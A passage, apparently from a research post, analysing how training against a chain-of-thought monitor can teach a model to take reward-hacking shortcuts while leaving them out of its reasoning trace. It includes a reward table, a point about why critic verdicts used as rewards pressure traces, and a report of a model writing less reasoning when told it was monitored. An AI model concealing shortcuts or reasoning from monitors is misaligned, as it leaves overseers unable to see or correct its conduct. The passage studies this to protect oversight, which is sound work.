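|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, mentioned in the trace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
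| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Without a penalty, the model gains nothing by leaving a shortcut out of its trace. If training penalizes mentioning the shortcut, the model's best strategy is to take it and not mention it. Honest work earns more reward only when training penalizes taking the shortcut. This requires a test that detects shortcuts without relying on the trace, and training will favor any shortcuts the test misses.

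A critic can therefore read a trace without creating this pressure, as long as its verdicts aren't used to train the generator. If it rejects an answer because the trace mentions a shortcut, the generator's weights don't change, so its next trace will be about as informative. When verdicts are used as rewards, training favors traces that the critic approves of. This gives developers a reason to hide the trace from the critic, even if reading it would make the verdicts more accurate. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier, whose scores trained the proof generator, saw only the finished proofs.

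Keeping the trace out of training doesn't protect it completely. In some cases, GPT-6 Astra wrote far less reasoning when OpenAI told the model it was monitoring its reasoning.
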